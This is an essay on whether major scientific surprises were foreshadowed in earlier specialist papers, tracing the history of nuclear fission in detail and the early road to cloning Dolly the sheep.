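# Were landmark scientific surprises visible beforehand in the specialist literature?

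## What would it mean for a discovery to be visible beforehand?

Some scientific discoveries surprise almost everyone, even specialists, and people notice only afterwards that earlier papers had pointed towards them. Nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into fragments of comparable size, is a well-documented case. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. A uranium nucleus has 92 protons and a barium nucleus has 56, and physicists assumed that a neutron could knock out two protons at most. Hahn and Strassmann (1939), in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, set out the chemistry carefully but did not commit themselves to the result. They wrote that they could not yet bring themselves to take "such a drastic step", and that a series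 of coincidences might have misled them. Yet four years earlier another German chemist, Ida Noddack, had suggested in print that a heavy nucleus under neutron bombardment might break up "into several large fragments" (quoted in Physics Today's *Ida Noddack*, 2016).

Whether that made fission visible beforehand depends on what one expects a reader to have foreseen, and on which reader one means.

### That, how and when

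A reader might foresee that someone will achieve a thing, how they will do it, or when. A person can be right about the first and badly wrong about the last, as Wilbur Wright was about powered flight. By 1900 he had believed for years that people could fly, and he called the belief an affliction in a letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, which the Library of Congress's *The Dream of Flight* quotes. He soon understood much of how to do it too, having realised that a pilot could control an aircraft by twisting its wings. In 1901, after a summer of disappointing glider trials, he told his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years, but the brothers flew on 17 December 1903.

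The remark about 50 years comes from a 1908 speech by Wilbur, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces. He was telling a self-deprecating story to an audience that had just given him a medal, and another version has him say a thousand years. Even if he said 50, one of the two people closest to solving the problem was wrong about the timing by a factor of more than twenty.

The explanation of how fission happens came after both the first suggestion of it and the experimental evidence. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, describes how the physicist Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out a mechanism over Christmas 1938, after Hahn had written to her about the barium. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid that absorbs a neutron, begins to wobble and pulls apart. Noddack had offered no such mechanism, so a reader in 1934 could have learned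 from her that uranium might split, but not why it should or that the proof was four years away.

Aaron Clauset, Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra, who use data on papers and careers to study how science works, placed 17 discoveries on a scale from unexpected to expected in a 2017 essay in *Science*. Clauset (2021) reproduces the scale in *Prediction and its limits for scientific discovery*. Antibiotics, programmable gene editing and the cosmic microwave background (faint radiation from the early universe) sit towards the unexpected end. The observation of gravitational waves, the structure of DNA and the sequence of the human genome sit towards the expected end. Clauset defines an expected discovery as one that follows an accumulation of theory and evidence and fits with other ideas. An unexpected discovery changes how people understand the world or finds a new use elsewhere. He calls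 discoveries between the two "normal", meaning that they are partly surprising and partly in line with what people already thought.

Sinatra used a jigsaw to explain the contrast to her university's news service. Finding the Higgs boson was like looking for the one missing piece. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, picked up a piece that belonged to no puzzle anyone was doing. According to Northeastern University's *Predicting discoveries*, it took 15 years for people to grasp penicillin's significance.

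The scale is useful, but it reflects the judgment of three people, who offer it as an illustration. It also gives each discovery a single position, which hides the difference between predicting that something will be discovered and predicting when. Gravitational waves count as expected, and they do follow from Einstein's 1915 general theory of relativity. But LIGO's *Gravitational Waves Detected 100 Years After Einstein's Prediction* (2016) reports their detection a century later. A physicist in 1960 who fully expected the waves could not have worked out from the theory when they would be detected.

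### Whose surprise?

Clauset and his co-authors placed each discovery relative to "existing knowledge", but no one person knows all of it. Evans, Petroff and King (2026) point out in *Advancing science by designing for surprise* that the same finding can be familiar to one audience and startling to another. They also report that scientists cite work in their immediate field roughly 500% more than work in distant fields. Scientists may read work they don't cite, but the figure suggests that a sign in one field can easily go unseen in another.

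Three groups of readers matter here. The smallest is the people working on the problem, perhaps a few dozen worldwide, who read everything relevant, including much that is never published. When they miss a discovery, it is seldom because they hadn't come across the idea. Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, remarked that physicists had already considered products much lighter than uranium and had rejected them for physical reasons. Hahn, Strassmann and Enrico Fermi's Rome group, which had begun the uranium experiments in 1934, also all knew of Noddack's paper.

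A suggestion can be in print and still be unknown to the wider discipline. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had been searching for a nuclear chain reaction for years and had good reason to care whether a nucleus could split. Pearson notes that he had not heard of Noddack's suggestion, which appeared in a journal that most physicists did not read. In a January 1939 letter quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*, Szilard told the financier Lewis Strauss that fission was "entirely unexpected and exciting news for the average physicist", and that the Princeton physics department was "like a stirred-up ant heap".

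Strauss himself was an outsider, as are governments, investors, journalists and the public. Outsiders rarely read specialist papers and depend on the press or on someone like Szilard to write to them. Early in 1940, *Scientific American* published *Don't Worry It Can't Happen* (Harrington, 1940), an article on uranium by one of its staff writers. By that summer nuclear research had become secret, so less of it was being published just when outsiders had most reason to consult it.

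So a discovery can be visible to one of these groups and invisible to the other two. Gene editing may be an example. Clauset and his colleagues seem to have placed it correctly for a newspaper reader, but a microbiologist might well have placed it elsewhere.

### Six kinds of precursor

A precursor is an earlier result, idea or tool that a specialist could have used to anticipate a discovery. Precursors come in at least six kinds, some more informative than others.

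- A *stated idea* is an outright description of what others later found, without a demonstration. Noddack's sentence of 1934 is one.
- An *unexplained result* is a measurement that the accepted theory fails to fit. Fermi's group expected to find one or two half-lives in bombarded uranium and reported more than four.
- A *partial success* achieves an easier version of the thing. In August 1901 Wilbur Wright glided 118 metres without an engine.
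- *Available parts* are the tools and materials a discovery needs, all in existence but not yet combined. Frisch confirmed fission in January 1939 with a simple ionisation chamber, an experiment that Pearson judges to have been no harder in 1935.
- A *measured trend* is a series of scores on the same test that shows how fast a field is advancing. CASP, a contest that has run every two years since 1994, provides one for the prediction of protein structures.
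- *Unpublished knowledge* is a result that some insiders know and the literature lacks. In 1936 Strassmann thought he had found barium in irradiated uranium, and Meitner told him to throw the result away.

A reader can learn from a stated idea that something may be possible, but usually not when it will happen. An unexplained result is less informative, because it shows only that the theory is wrong somewhere. The groups in Berlin and Paris spent years trying to fit the extra half-lives into the existing theory, and by 1937 the Berlin researchers had at least nine radioactive decays to account for. Available parts can help a reader see how to make a discovery, but only if the reader already has the goal in mind; an ionisation chamber in 1935 suggested nothing to anyone who was not looking for fission.

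Partial successes are so hard to interpret that even two people who witness one can draw nearly opposite conclusions from it. Chanute watched the 1901 glides and was thoroughly impressed. Wilbur, who had flown them, knew that the machine had produced about a third of the lift he had calculated, and he despaired of human flight on the way home.

Of the six, only a measured trend directly helps predict when a discovery will come. The trend has to continue, and someone must have thought of the test years in advance, but most of science has no such test.

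The *lead time* is the interval between the first readable precursor and the discovery. For fission, it is about four years, counting from Noddack's paper. That figure is less certain than it looks, because it depends on which precursor is counted and on who is reading. A physicist who never saw the journal Noddack published in had no lead time. Meitner had a different and much shorter advantage, because Hahn told her privately. Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper on 22 December 1938 and it appeared on 6 January 1939, so she and Frisch had about two weeks' start on everyone else, which they used to solve the puzzle.

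A long lead time does not necessarily make a good warning, either. Anfinsen (1972), a biochemist, closed his Nobel lecture by saying that growing data and better theory were making it "more realistic" to predict a protein's shape in advance. He looked forward to the day "when we can predict" such shapes, but gave no date. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicted many of them accurately, came 48 years later, so a reader who took the lecture as a warning would have had to stay alert for an entire career.

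### Why it matters whether anyone could have known

Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission nine months before the Second World War began. Pearson thinks the war would almost certainly have taken a different form if the discovery had come even two years earlier, but he doesn't say which form. The war might have turned nuclear sooner, or the fear of nuclear weapons might have prevented it. Fermi had a working reactor in Chicago by December 1942, and the United States used two atomic bombs in the summer of 1945. A government that had understood the possibility in 1934 would have had eleven years to think about it before the bombs were used, rather than six and a half at best.

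If the specialist literature contained readable signs of surprises this large, a government or funding agency could prepare for others by paying people to follow the right journals across fields and report what they see. That would cost little compared with almost any other form of preparation. If the signs were not readable, the warning would have to come from elsewhere, such as insiders willing to talk before they publish or direct tests of what a new technique can do. The signs may also have been clear only to the few dozen people working on the problem. In that case, a government would have to find those people, ask them, and hope that they have not talked themselves out of the answer as Fermi's group did. Governments that want notice of a *capability jump* in AI, meaning a gain much larger or earlier than the previous trend or expert forecasts implied, face the same choice about where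 to look.

CU Boulder's *The possibilities and limits of using data to predict scientific discoveries* (2017) reports that Clauset and his co-authors advise us to "hedge our bets" by supporting many kinds of scientist and approach, rather than concentrating on predicting individual discoveries. They also suggest that workshop papers, preprints and rejected grant proposals would be better data for prediction than published articles. Much of that material is what the list above calls unpublished knowledge, so their suggestion implies that signs of a discovery reach the journals late.

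### The five cases

Fission is one of five discoveries that can be examined more closely. The others are the cloning of an adult mammal; the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA many millions of times; CRISPR gene editing, which adapts a bacterial defence system to cut DNA at a chosen place; and the accurate prediction of a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Each surprised the public and many scientists.

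Each of the five cases is also on the list because it succeeded. Searching backwards from a success will nearly always turn up something that looks like a sign, and Nautilus' *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* (2024) warns of hindsight "transforming chance into destiny". The cases can show that signs existed, who could have read them and how early, but not how often equally promising signs led nowhere.

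| Discovery | Date | Where the precursors lay |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | December 1938; in print January 1939 | Radiochemistry and nuclear physics |
| Cloning of an adult mammal (Dolly the sheep) | Birth July 1996; announcement February 1997 | Embryology and livestock research |
| PCR | Idea 1983; first publication 1985 | Biochemistry of DNA synthesis |
| CRISPR gene editing | 2012; in human cells January 2013 | Microbiology |
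| Accurate protein structure prediction (AlphaFold 2) | November 2020 | Structural biology, analysis of protein sequences, machine learning |

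## Could physicists have seen nuclear fission coming before December 1938?

Physicists could have tested for fission from about 1935, but they had good reason to think the test would fail. Noddack had already suggested that a nucleus might split, laboratories had the equipment, and physicists could have calculated from published data how much energy a splitting nucleus would release. But they had no believable explanation of how a slow neutron could break a heavy nucleus, and the best theory of the day implied that it couldn't. That objection weakened in 1936 and 1937, which makes the last two years of delay harder to excuse than the first two.

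### From element 93 to barium

In the spring of 1934 Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding one element after another with neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. In many elements a nucleus absorbed a neutron and later emitted an electron. This emission, called beta decay, turns a neutron into a proton and so moves the atom one place up the periodic table. Uranium, number 92, was the heaviest known element, so the same reaction in uranium should have produced a new element, number 93.

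Each radioactive substance has its own half-life, the time in which half of it decays. Fermi (1934), in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, reported at least five half-lives in irradiated uranium and concentrated on one of 13 minutes. By adding known elements to the irradiated solution and separating them again, he ruled out uranium and most of the elements between it and lead (number 82) as the 13-minute substance. The substance came out of solution with manganese and with rhenium, as chemists expected element 93 to do. Fermi admitted that the rhenium evidence was not very strong and thought it premature to settle on a chain of decays.

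The substance was really technetium, element 43, a fragment of a split uranium nucleus. Technetium lies between manganese and rhenium in the same column of the periodic table, so it passed the chemical test for element 93. In *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, Emilio Segrè recalls that Franco Baroncelli repeated the old procedure decades later and separated technetium with it. Segrè had belonged to the Rome group and isolated technetium in 1937, but he did not connect it to the uranium work.

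Noddack criticised Fermi's chemistry. She had helped to discover rhenium and knew how such elements behave. Cordeiro, Ferreira and Soares (2025) translate her whole paper in *Fissão nuclear e transurânicos em nove traduções*, and most of it concerns method. She asked why Fermi had stopped at lead and why he had skipped polonium. She then dissolved a few milligrams of nearly every stable element in nitric acid, repeated his manganese step and found that thirteen of them precipitated wholly or partly with the manganese, as did polonium. So the behaviour of the 13-minute substance proved very little. Noddack then added her remark about large fragments, which she expected to be isotopes of known elements far from uranium in the periodic table.

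That remark takes up a few lines. Noddack spent much of the rest of the paper on Odolen Koblic, who had announced that summer that he had found element 93, which he named bohemium, in ore from Joachimsthal. She analysed his samples and found tungsten and vanadium. A reader in 1934 would have found a warning against careless claims and a speculation that Noddack had not supported with an energy estimate or an experiment.

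The Rome group took Noddack seriously as a chemist. In later papers they ruled out polonium, as she had asked, but they did not address her suggestion of large fragments. Historians have attributed this neglect to her sex, her politics, the gap between chemistry and physics, and her reputation. Pearson reports Segrè's suggestion that Noddack and her husband had damaged their credibility by wrongly claiming to have found element 43 in 1925. Holden (1989), in *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, argues that this cannot have counted against her in 1934, because nobody made the real element until 1937. Colleagues could have doubted the claim before it was disproved, but Meitner and Frisch were still using the Noddacks' name for the element, masurium, in 1939. Cordeiro and colleagues think the most solid explanation is that her idea made no physical sense under the nuclear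 model of the time. That best fits what the Rome group did, and it may also explain why Noddack never tried the experiment herself, which Segrè found astounding.

Fermi's group stopped working on uranium in 1935, leaving the work to groups in Berlin and Paris. In Berlin, Meitner, Hahn and Strassmann kept finding new radioactive products and assigning them to elements near uranium in the periodic table. Pearson reports that Strassmann found barium in 1936 and that Meitner rejected the result, a story taken from a biography of Strassmann that appeared 45 years later. The result was never published, so no outside reader could have used it.

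By 1937 the Berlin group's decay scheme relied on unusual nuclear behavior. Of at least nine half-lives, the group assigned six to elements beyond uranium. In the scheme, one nucleus underwent beta decay several times in a row, although natural heavy elements undergo at most two beta decays before they emit an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). The group also had to suppose that the same nucleus could exist in several long-lived energy states, and that its decay products inherited this property. Segrè says that nobody had seen such a thing before, and that physicists in 1989 still knew of fewer than a handful of cases. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, Meitner and Frisch admitted that the long chain of decays had always puzzled them.

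In Paris, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić wrapped the irradiated uranium in copper foil to block its natural background of weaker radiation. This let them detect a 3.5-hour activity that the Berlin group had missed. It behaved like lanthanum, element 57. They first looked for it among the heavy elements, because actinium (element 89) is chemically similar to lanthanum, but by July 1938 they had shown that it was not actinium. They wrote that its properties were those of lanthanum, except that they could partly separate it from lanthanum by repeated crystallisation.

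That exception probably kept them from making the discovery. Holden thinks they had a mixture of two fission products, lanthanum with a half-life of 3.9 hours and yttrium with one of 3.54 hours, and that the crystallisation was separating the two. If the half-lives had been a little further apart, they might have noticed two substances and identified one of them. Hahn was convinced that Joliot-Curie's chemistry was wrong, nicknamed the substance "curiosum", and set out to repeat her work.

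Hahn and Strassmann soon found three radioactive substances that they took for radium, element 88. This was also hard to explain, because a uranium nucleus would have to emit two alpha particles to become radium, and they could not see how a slow neutron would supply the energy. Meitner had fled to Sweden that summer and was advising them by letter. In *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, Sime (2015), Meitner's biographer, credits her with urgently asking them to test the radium again.

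Radium and barium are chemically so alike that Hahn and Strassmann had been using barium to carry the supposed radium out of solution. Chemists could still tell them apart by crystallising barium bromide in stages, because radium collects in the early crystals. The supposed radium stayed evenly spread. Hahn and Strassmann then mixed it with a known isotope of radium and crystallised the two together. The known radium collected in the early crystals and the supposed radium did not, so it had to be barium. They also noticed that the mass numbers of barium and technetium, 138 and 101, add up to 239, the total for uranium-238 plus a neutron.

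### Why a nucleus should not have been able to split

The two parts of a dividing nucleus repel each other once they are apart, because both are positively charged. While they are touching, a much stronger force of very short range holds them together. To separate, they have to pass a barrier that they do not have enough energy to get over. In 1928 the Russian physicist George Gamow used quantum mechanics to explain how an alpha particle occasionally leaks through such a barrier.

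In Gamow's theory, the chance of leaking through the nuclear barrier falls exponentially with a quantity that includes the product of the two charges. That product is 2 × 90, or 180, when uranium emits an alpha particle, and 46 × 46, or 2,116, when it divides into equal halves. The halves are also far heavier than an alpha particle, which reduces the chance further. According to Pearson, the theory makes an even split 10^−453 times as probable as the ejection of an alpha particle for uranium and slow neutrons. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so by this calculation nobody would ever see a nucleus divide.

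Pearson does not name anyone who worked out that figure in the 1930s. Physicists seem to have relied on Gamow's success in explaining alpha decay and on the rule of thumb that nuclei emit nothing heavier than an alpha particle. The rule had no known exceptions at the time.

The calculation rests on an assumption about what happens when a neutron hits a nucleus. Until 1936 most physicists thought that the neutron struck one small cluster of particles and knocked it out without disturbing the rest. Experiments with slow neutrons had begun to contradict this. A heavy nucleus could absorb neutrons of one energy hundreds of times more readily than neutrons whose energy differed by only a few electronvolts. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a state with such a sharply defined energy must last about 10^−16 seconds. A neutron would cross the nucleus in about 10^−21 seconds, so it was evidently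 staying about a hundred thousand times longer than a simple collision would take.

In 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr concluded that a neutron entering a nucleus collides with its neighbours, which collide with theirs, until the whole nucleus shares the energy. He called the result a compound nucleus. In this model all the particles in the nucleus took part in the reaction, but fission still seemed impossible, because a large fragment would have to tunnel through the energy barrier around the nucleus.

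Meitner and Frisch removed that obstacle by picturing the nucleus as a wobbling drop. Surface tension holds a drop in a sphere, but in a nucleus the repulsion between protons works against it, and they estimated that the two would cancel at around 100 protons. Uranium has 92, so its shape is only just stable. An absorbed neutron adds 6 or 7 million electronvolts (MeV), enough to split the nucleus. The fragments don't have to leak through Gamow's barrier, because the nucleus gets over it by deforming.

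The pieces of this explanation had been in print for at least a year. Stuewer (2013), in *An Act of Creation*, traces them to two groups of physicists who used the liquid-drop model for different purposes. Gamow invented the model in 1928, and he, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker used it to calculate the masses of nuclei at rest. Bohr and his assistant Fritz Kalckar used it to study how an excited nucleus moves. Meitner, in Berlin, knew the first group's work. Frisch worked at Bohr's institute and had drawn the pictures for Bohr's lectures.

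Bohr came close to predicting fission. In 1936 he wrote that a violent enough impact might make a whole nucleus explode, but he was thinking of particles with energies of about a thousand MeV and of debris flying out in all directions. When he and Kalckar considered vibrations in October 1937, they treated the nucleus as an elastic solid because they doubted that surface tension governed its changes of shape. Pearson thinks they might well have predicted fission if they had treated it as a liquid. When Frisch explained fission to him in January 1939, Bohr understood at once and exclaimed, "Oh what idiots we all have been!" I would therefore count fission as something a theorist could have predicted from October 1937 onward.

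### The energy of a splitting nucleus

The energy estimate was available even earlier. A nucleus weighs slightly less than the protons and neutrons that make it up, and the missing mass corresponds, by Einstein's E = mc², to the energy that binds them. This binding energy is about 7.6 MeV per proton or neutron in uranium and about 8.5 MeV in medium-weight nuclei. Splitting a uranium nucleus into two medium-weight ones therefore releases about 0.9 MeV for each of its roughly 235 particles, or about 210 MeV in total. By comparison, an alpha particle from uranium carries about 4 MeV.

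Meitner was able to do this sum on a walk in the snow because she more or less knew the curve of nuclear masses by heart. Frisch checked it another way, from the electrical repulsion between the fragments. If one fragment has 56 protons and the other 36, and their centres start about 15 femtometres apart (a femtometre is a millionth of a millionth of a millimetre), the ordinary formula for this repulsion gives about 190 MeV. The two methods use different data, and their agreement helped persuade Meitner and Frisch that the picture was right.

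Heisenberg showed the curve of nuclear masses at a conference in Brussels in October 1933, with Meitner in the audience, several months before Fermi irradiated any uranium. Yet Pearson finds no sign that anyone recognized what the curve implied for uranium until after fission was discovered.

The sum would not have settled the matter, because it shows that splitting releases energy but not how often splitting happens. In 1934, Gamow's barrier would still have been a reason to doubt that nuclei split. But experimenters would have known to look for bursts of ionisation dozens of times larger than those from alpha particles. They might also have had a motive to look, since heavy nuclei hold more neutrons per proton than lighter ones. A split should therefore leave some neutrons over, and those could split further nuclei. Pearson believes that the prospect of such a chain reaction would have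 made Fermi look harder at Noddack's paper.

### Aluminium foil and faulty electronics

At least three laboratories were running apparatus that could have detected fission, but they blocked or misread the signal. Fermi's group placed uranium in front of an ionisation chamber, a gas-filled vessel that registers an electrical pulse when a charged particle passes through. They were looking for alpha particles from new, short-lived substances, which they expected to travel further than the ordinary ones from uranium, so they covered the sample with thin aluminium foil to stop the ordinary ones. The foil also stopped the fission fragments, which carry far more energy than alpha particles but are so highly charged that they lose it within a few millimetres of air. The group never published this negative result. Segrè, who recounts the experiment, doubts that they would have understood the large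 pulses if they had seen them.

In Berlin, Meitner asked the physicist Gottfried von Droste to look for the alpha particles that should accompany Hahn's radium. According to Holden, the trace on von Droste's oscilloscope occasionally shot off the top of the screen. He attributed this to electrostatic effects and eliminated it with aluminium foil, which blocked the fission fragments. Chadwick and Maurice Goldhaber, at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, also missed the fragments because they used a foil. Segrè had heard that a group in Zurich saw the big pulses and blamed the detector. Most of these stories are recollections from fifty years later, and the Zurich one is hearsay, so they are better evidence that the experiment was feasible than of what any one person saw.

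Once Frisch knew what to look for, he needed only a simple experiment, which he describes in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (1939). He lined a chamber with uranium, left out the foil and set his counter to ignore small pulses. He recorded about 15 large pulses a minute, but none in several hours when he removed either the neutron source or the uranium. The largest pulses corresponded to at least 70 MeV, far more than the energy of any alpha particle.

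### Szilard and the "moonshine" remark

Szilard was already searching for a chain reaction, which gave him a motive that Fermi lacked. But he missed Noddack's paper, *On Element 93*, which appeared in the applied chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie*. The uranium groups had reason to follow anything about element 93, and Noddack sent a copy to Rome herself. The title would not have attracted someone interested in chain reactions, and the text did not mention energy or spare neutrons. Pearson is sure that Szilard would have pursued the idea if he had heard of it. He probably would have, although he would have met the barrier objection like everyone else.

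Few eminent physicists shared his hopes. At a British scientific meeting in 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who directed the Cavendish Laboratory, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". People often quote this as an *impossibility claim*, an expert statement that something cannot be done. *Nuclear Fission: Reaction to the Discovery in 1939* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the full sentence, in which Rutherford limited his claim to the means and knowledge then available. He had a sound reason for doubt, since his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had just split lithium nuclei with protons, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it released.

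Rutherford was right about 1933, but an outsider who took him to mean "never" was wrong within six years. Badash and colleagues document four decades of public talk about atomic energy, including the chemist Frederick Soddy's 1903 warning that the earth was a storehouse of explosives awaiting a detonator, but none of that talk singled out uranium and neutrons as the combination to watch.

### Physicists or chemists?

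Pearson blames the delay chiefly on the physicists' belief that nothing large could leave a nucleus. Sime objects that this excuses the chemists, who assumed that elements beyond uranium would resemble rhenium, osmium and the other metals in the row above. In fact those elements form a separate series, the actinides, and behave more like the rare earths. As long as Hahn, a leading radiochemist, was certain that he had produced elements beyond uranium, physicists saw no pressing reason to rethink their ideas about the nucleus.

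Pearson (2015), in a reply also titled *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, accepts the point about the periodic table but doubts that a correct table would have changed much. Fermi had already ignored one warning sign, the surplus of half-lives, and might have ignored Noddack anyway. Pearson adds that Fermi was cautious about his new elements, and that his successors accepted them uncritically as the anomalies accumulated.

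Sime's argument is the stronger one for the years after 1934. With the correct periodic table, chemists would have expected element 93 to resemble a rare earth, and the rhenium-like behaviour of the 13-minute substance would have counted against Fermi's interpretation. Instead, their mistaken chemistry seemed to confirm the physicists' error. The chemists' error also lasted longer. In a second paper with Strassmann after the barium result, Hahn (1939) still held that their "transuranic elements" kept their places in the periodic table. At Berkeley that year, Segrè found that a two-day activity from irradiated uranium behaved like a rare earth, but he did not recognise it as element 93 because he expected that element to behave like rhenium.

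In 1934 Aristid von Grosse, a chemist in Chicago, also questioned this assumption in print, suggesting that the new elements might belong to a second series of rare earths. Holden believes that nobody working on uranium read those articles until after the discovery of fission.

### How a near miss grew

In 1938 Katharine Way, a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, used the liquid-drop model to study the magnetism of spinning nuclei. Her equations had no solution for a highly charged nucleus that rotated fast enough. She told her supervisor, John Wheeler, about this, and presented the work at a physics meeting in New York. A year later Wheeler worked out the detailed theory of fission with Bohr. In hindsight, the missing solution meant that such a nucleus becomes unstable and breaks apart.

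Shells and Pebbles' *The Discovery of Fission and Katharine Way* compares Wheeler's later accounts of Way's result. In 1977 he told a symposium that the fault had seemed to lie in the model, which also gave the wrong values for nuclear magnetism. In a 1978 letter nominating Way for a prize, he called her result a precursor of fission, "if we had only known it". In his 1998 autobiography he dated the result several years before the discovery, although the gap was only months. He also wrote that he and Way might have thought of fission if they had followed her lead.

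This looks like *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. The essay suggests specific causes. Wheeler had been reading about Noddack, whose suggestion really did come years early, and may have blended the two stories. He also often wondered whether an earlier bomb would have saved his brother, who died in the war in 1944.

Way and Wheeler had to decide whether their equations failed at high spin because the nucleus itself became unstable or because the model was inadequate. They chose the second explanation, a reasonable choice given that the model was rough and already failing elsewhere. Way published the work in May 1939, after news of fission had spread. She mentioned the discovery briefly in her introduction and did not claim to have anticipated it.

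## Did published work point to the cloning of an adult mammal?

Published work pointed to adult cloning more plainly than it had pointed to fission. A German embryologist proposed the experiment in 1938, other biologists achieved easier versions of it in frogs, sheep and cattle, and in March 1996 *Nature* published the method that produced Dolly. Many biologists still thought nobody would ever clone an adult mammal, because a long run of attempts had failed. Those failures had two possible explanations.

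### The limit in frogs

An animal grows from one fertilised egg, which divides into cells that gradually specialise as skin, nerve, muscle and other types. Biologists call this differentiation, and they long debated whether a specialised cell keeps a complete, usable set of genes. *A Fantastical Experiment* (Travis, 1997) describes the test that Hans Spemann suggested in 1938, which was to replace an egg's nucleus with one from a specialised cell and see whether an animal develops. Spemann called the idea "fantastical" because nobody then had the tools for it.

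*Nuclear Transplantation as a Method for Cloning Embryos* (Prather, 1990) explains how the procedure, now called nuclear transfer, works in mammals. The researcher holds an unfertilised egg still with a suction pipette and draws out its chromosomes with another. Drugs that loosen the egg's internal skeleton keep it from bursting. The researcher then slips a donor cell under the egg's outer coat and applies an electric pulse, which fuses the two cells and starts the egg developing, as a sperm normally would. Any resulting embryo goes into a surrogate mother. For the embryo to develop normally, proteins in the egg must make the donor nucleus stop behaving like the nucleus of a specialised cell, a change biologists call reprogramming.

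Robert Briggs and Thomas King got the method to work in frogs in 1952, using nuclei from early embryos. In 1962 John Gurdon produced adult frogs from the gut cells of tadpoles, though only about 1% of his transfers succeeded (Alberio and Wolf, 2021, *25th Anniversary of Cloning by Somatic-Cell Nuclear Transfer*). Fewer embryos survived when the donor was older. When Gurdon's group used skin cells from adult frogs in 1975, 4% of the nuclei produced tadpoles and none produced an adult frog.

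One explanation was that cells lose or permanently disable genes as they specialise, which would make adult cloning hopeless. The other was that the transfer itself damaged the nucleus. A frog egg divides so soon after activation that a nucleus from a slowly dividing adult cell has about an hour to copy all its DNA, and its chromosomes may break if it doesn't finish in time. Rossant wrote in *The Science of Animal Cloning*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, that careful analysis at the time favoured the second explanation. By the early 1970s the researchers had concluded that differentiation involves no major irreversible change to DNA. Later experiments supported this conclusion; when biologists fused muscle cells with other kinds of cell, for example, the other cells' nuclei switched on muscle genes.

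The published evidence that adult nuclei could be reprogrammed was already good in the 1980s, but most people seem to have remembered that the frog experiments had not produced an adult frog. Ian Wilmut, who led the Dolly project at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, recalls in *My Eureka Moment* (2010) that the frog results led people to believe they would never clone adult mammals.

### "Biologically impossible"

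Mice seemed more promising than frogs because a mouse egg takes about a day to divide. In 1981 Karl Illmensee and Peter Hoppe reported three mice grown from nuclei of the inner cell mass, the cluster of cells in an early embryo that becomes the fetus. First and Prather list several groups that could not repeat the result. Wilmut thinks in hindsight that the report diverted mouse research. A panel of independent scientists examined the claim, and one member, Davor Solter, began his own experiments to find out what nuclear transfer could do.

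Solter and James McGrath developed a gentler technique that moved nuclei without piercing the egg's membrane. When they exchanged nuclei between newly fertilised mouse eggs, 95% of the eggs grew into healthy-looking early embryos. With nuclei from two-cell embryos, the figure fell to 19%. *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development* (McGrath and Solter, 1984) reported complete failure with nuclei from four-cell embryos, eight-cell embryos and the inner cell mass. Wilmut quotes their conclusion that "the cloning of mammals, by simple nuclear transfer, is biologically impossible" and says it had an enormous influence on scientists and the public. Researchers had just spent several years on a positive result that nobody could reproduce, which probably gave a careful negative result extra authority.

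The experiments were sound, but the conclusion went well beyond them, for two reasons.

First, McGrath and Solter put nuclei into fertilised eggs, late in the first cell cycle. In a follow-up paper, *Nucleocytoplasmic interactions in the mouse embryo*, they acknowledged that this might have been too late for the signals that reprogramme nuclei to act. They tried again with unfertilised eggs that they had activated less than three hours earlier. Of 198 eggs that received nuclei from embryos of eight to sixteen cells, 57% never divided and 31% divided only once. About 3% reached the eight-cell stage or later, though they had not confirmed that those embryos carried the donor's genes. They planned to look for conditions that would improve the rate, which suggests that they did not think the goal biologically impossible. Rossant reports that in 1993 another group obtained live mice by putting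 nuclei from eight-cell embryos into unfertilised eggs.

Second, species differ in how long the egg has to reprogramme a nucleus. An early embryo runs on proteins and instructions that the mother stored in the egg, then later switches on its own genes. A mouse embryo does this at the two-cell stage and a sheep embryo at eight to sixteen cells, so a sheep's egg has two or three more rounds of division to reprogramme the nucleus. A failure in mice was therefore weak evidence about sheep or cattle.

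### Willadsen's lambs and the conversation in Dublin

Steen Willadsen, a Danish vet working in Cambridge, reported the first cloned sheep in *Nature* in 1986, little more than a year after the claim of impossibility. He had used nuclei from embryos of eight or sixteen cells. McGrath and Solter reasonably objected that his clones did not prove that the egg had reprogrammed the nuclei, because Willadsen had already shown that a single cell from an eight-cell sheep embryo sometimes grows into a lamb without being combined with an egg.

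Researchers also noticed that nuclear transfer seemed to work only up to about two cells in mice, eight or sixteen in sheep and cattle, and many thousands in frogs. Each limit roughly matched the stage at which the embryo's own genes take over. For a time, Wilmut and others in the field thought they might never get far past that point. A specialist who had read everything in print at the end of 1986 could reasonably have agreed.

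In January 1987 Wilmut attended the annual meeting of the International Embryo Transfer Society in Dublin. In a bar there, Geoff Mahon, a friend who worked for Granada, a Texas company that had briefly employed Willadsen, told him that Willadsen had produced calves from embryos at the blastocyst stage, when an embryo has many more than eight cells and has been using its own genes for days. Wilmut visited Willadsen in Calgary later that year, and Willadsen confirmed the result and described his techniques openly. By October Wilmut was meeting commercial partners, whose money allowed him to recruit Keith Campbell, a cell biologist.

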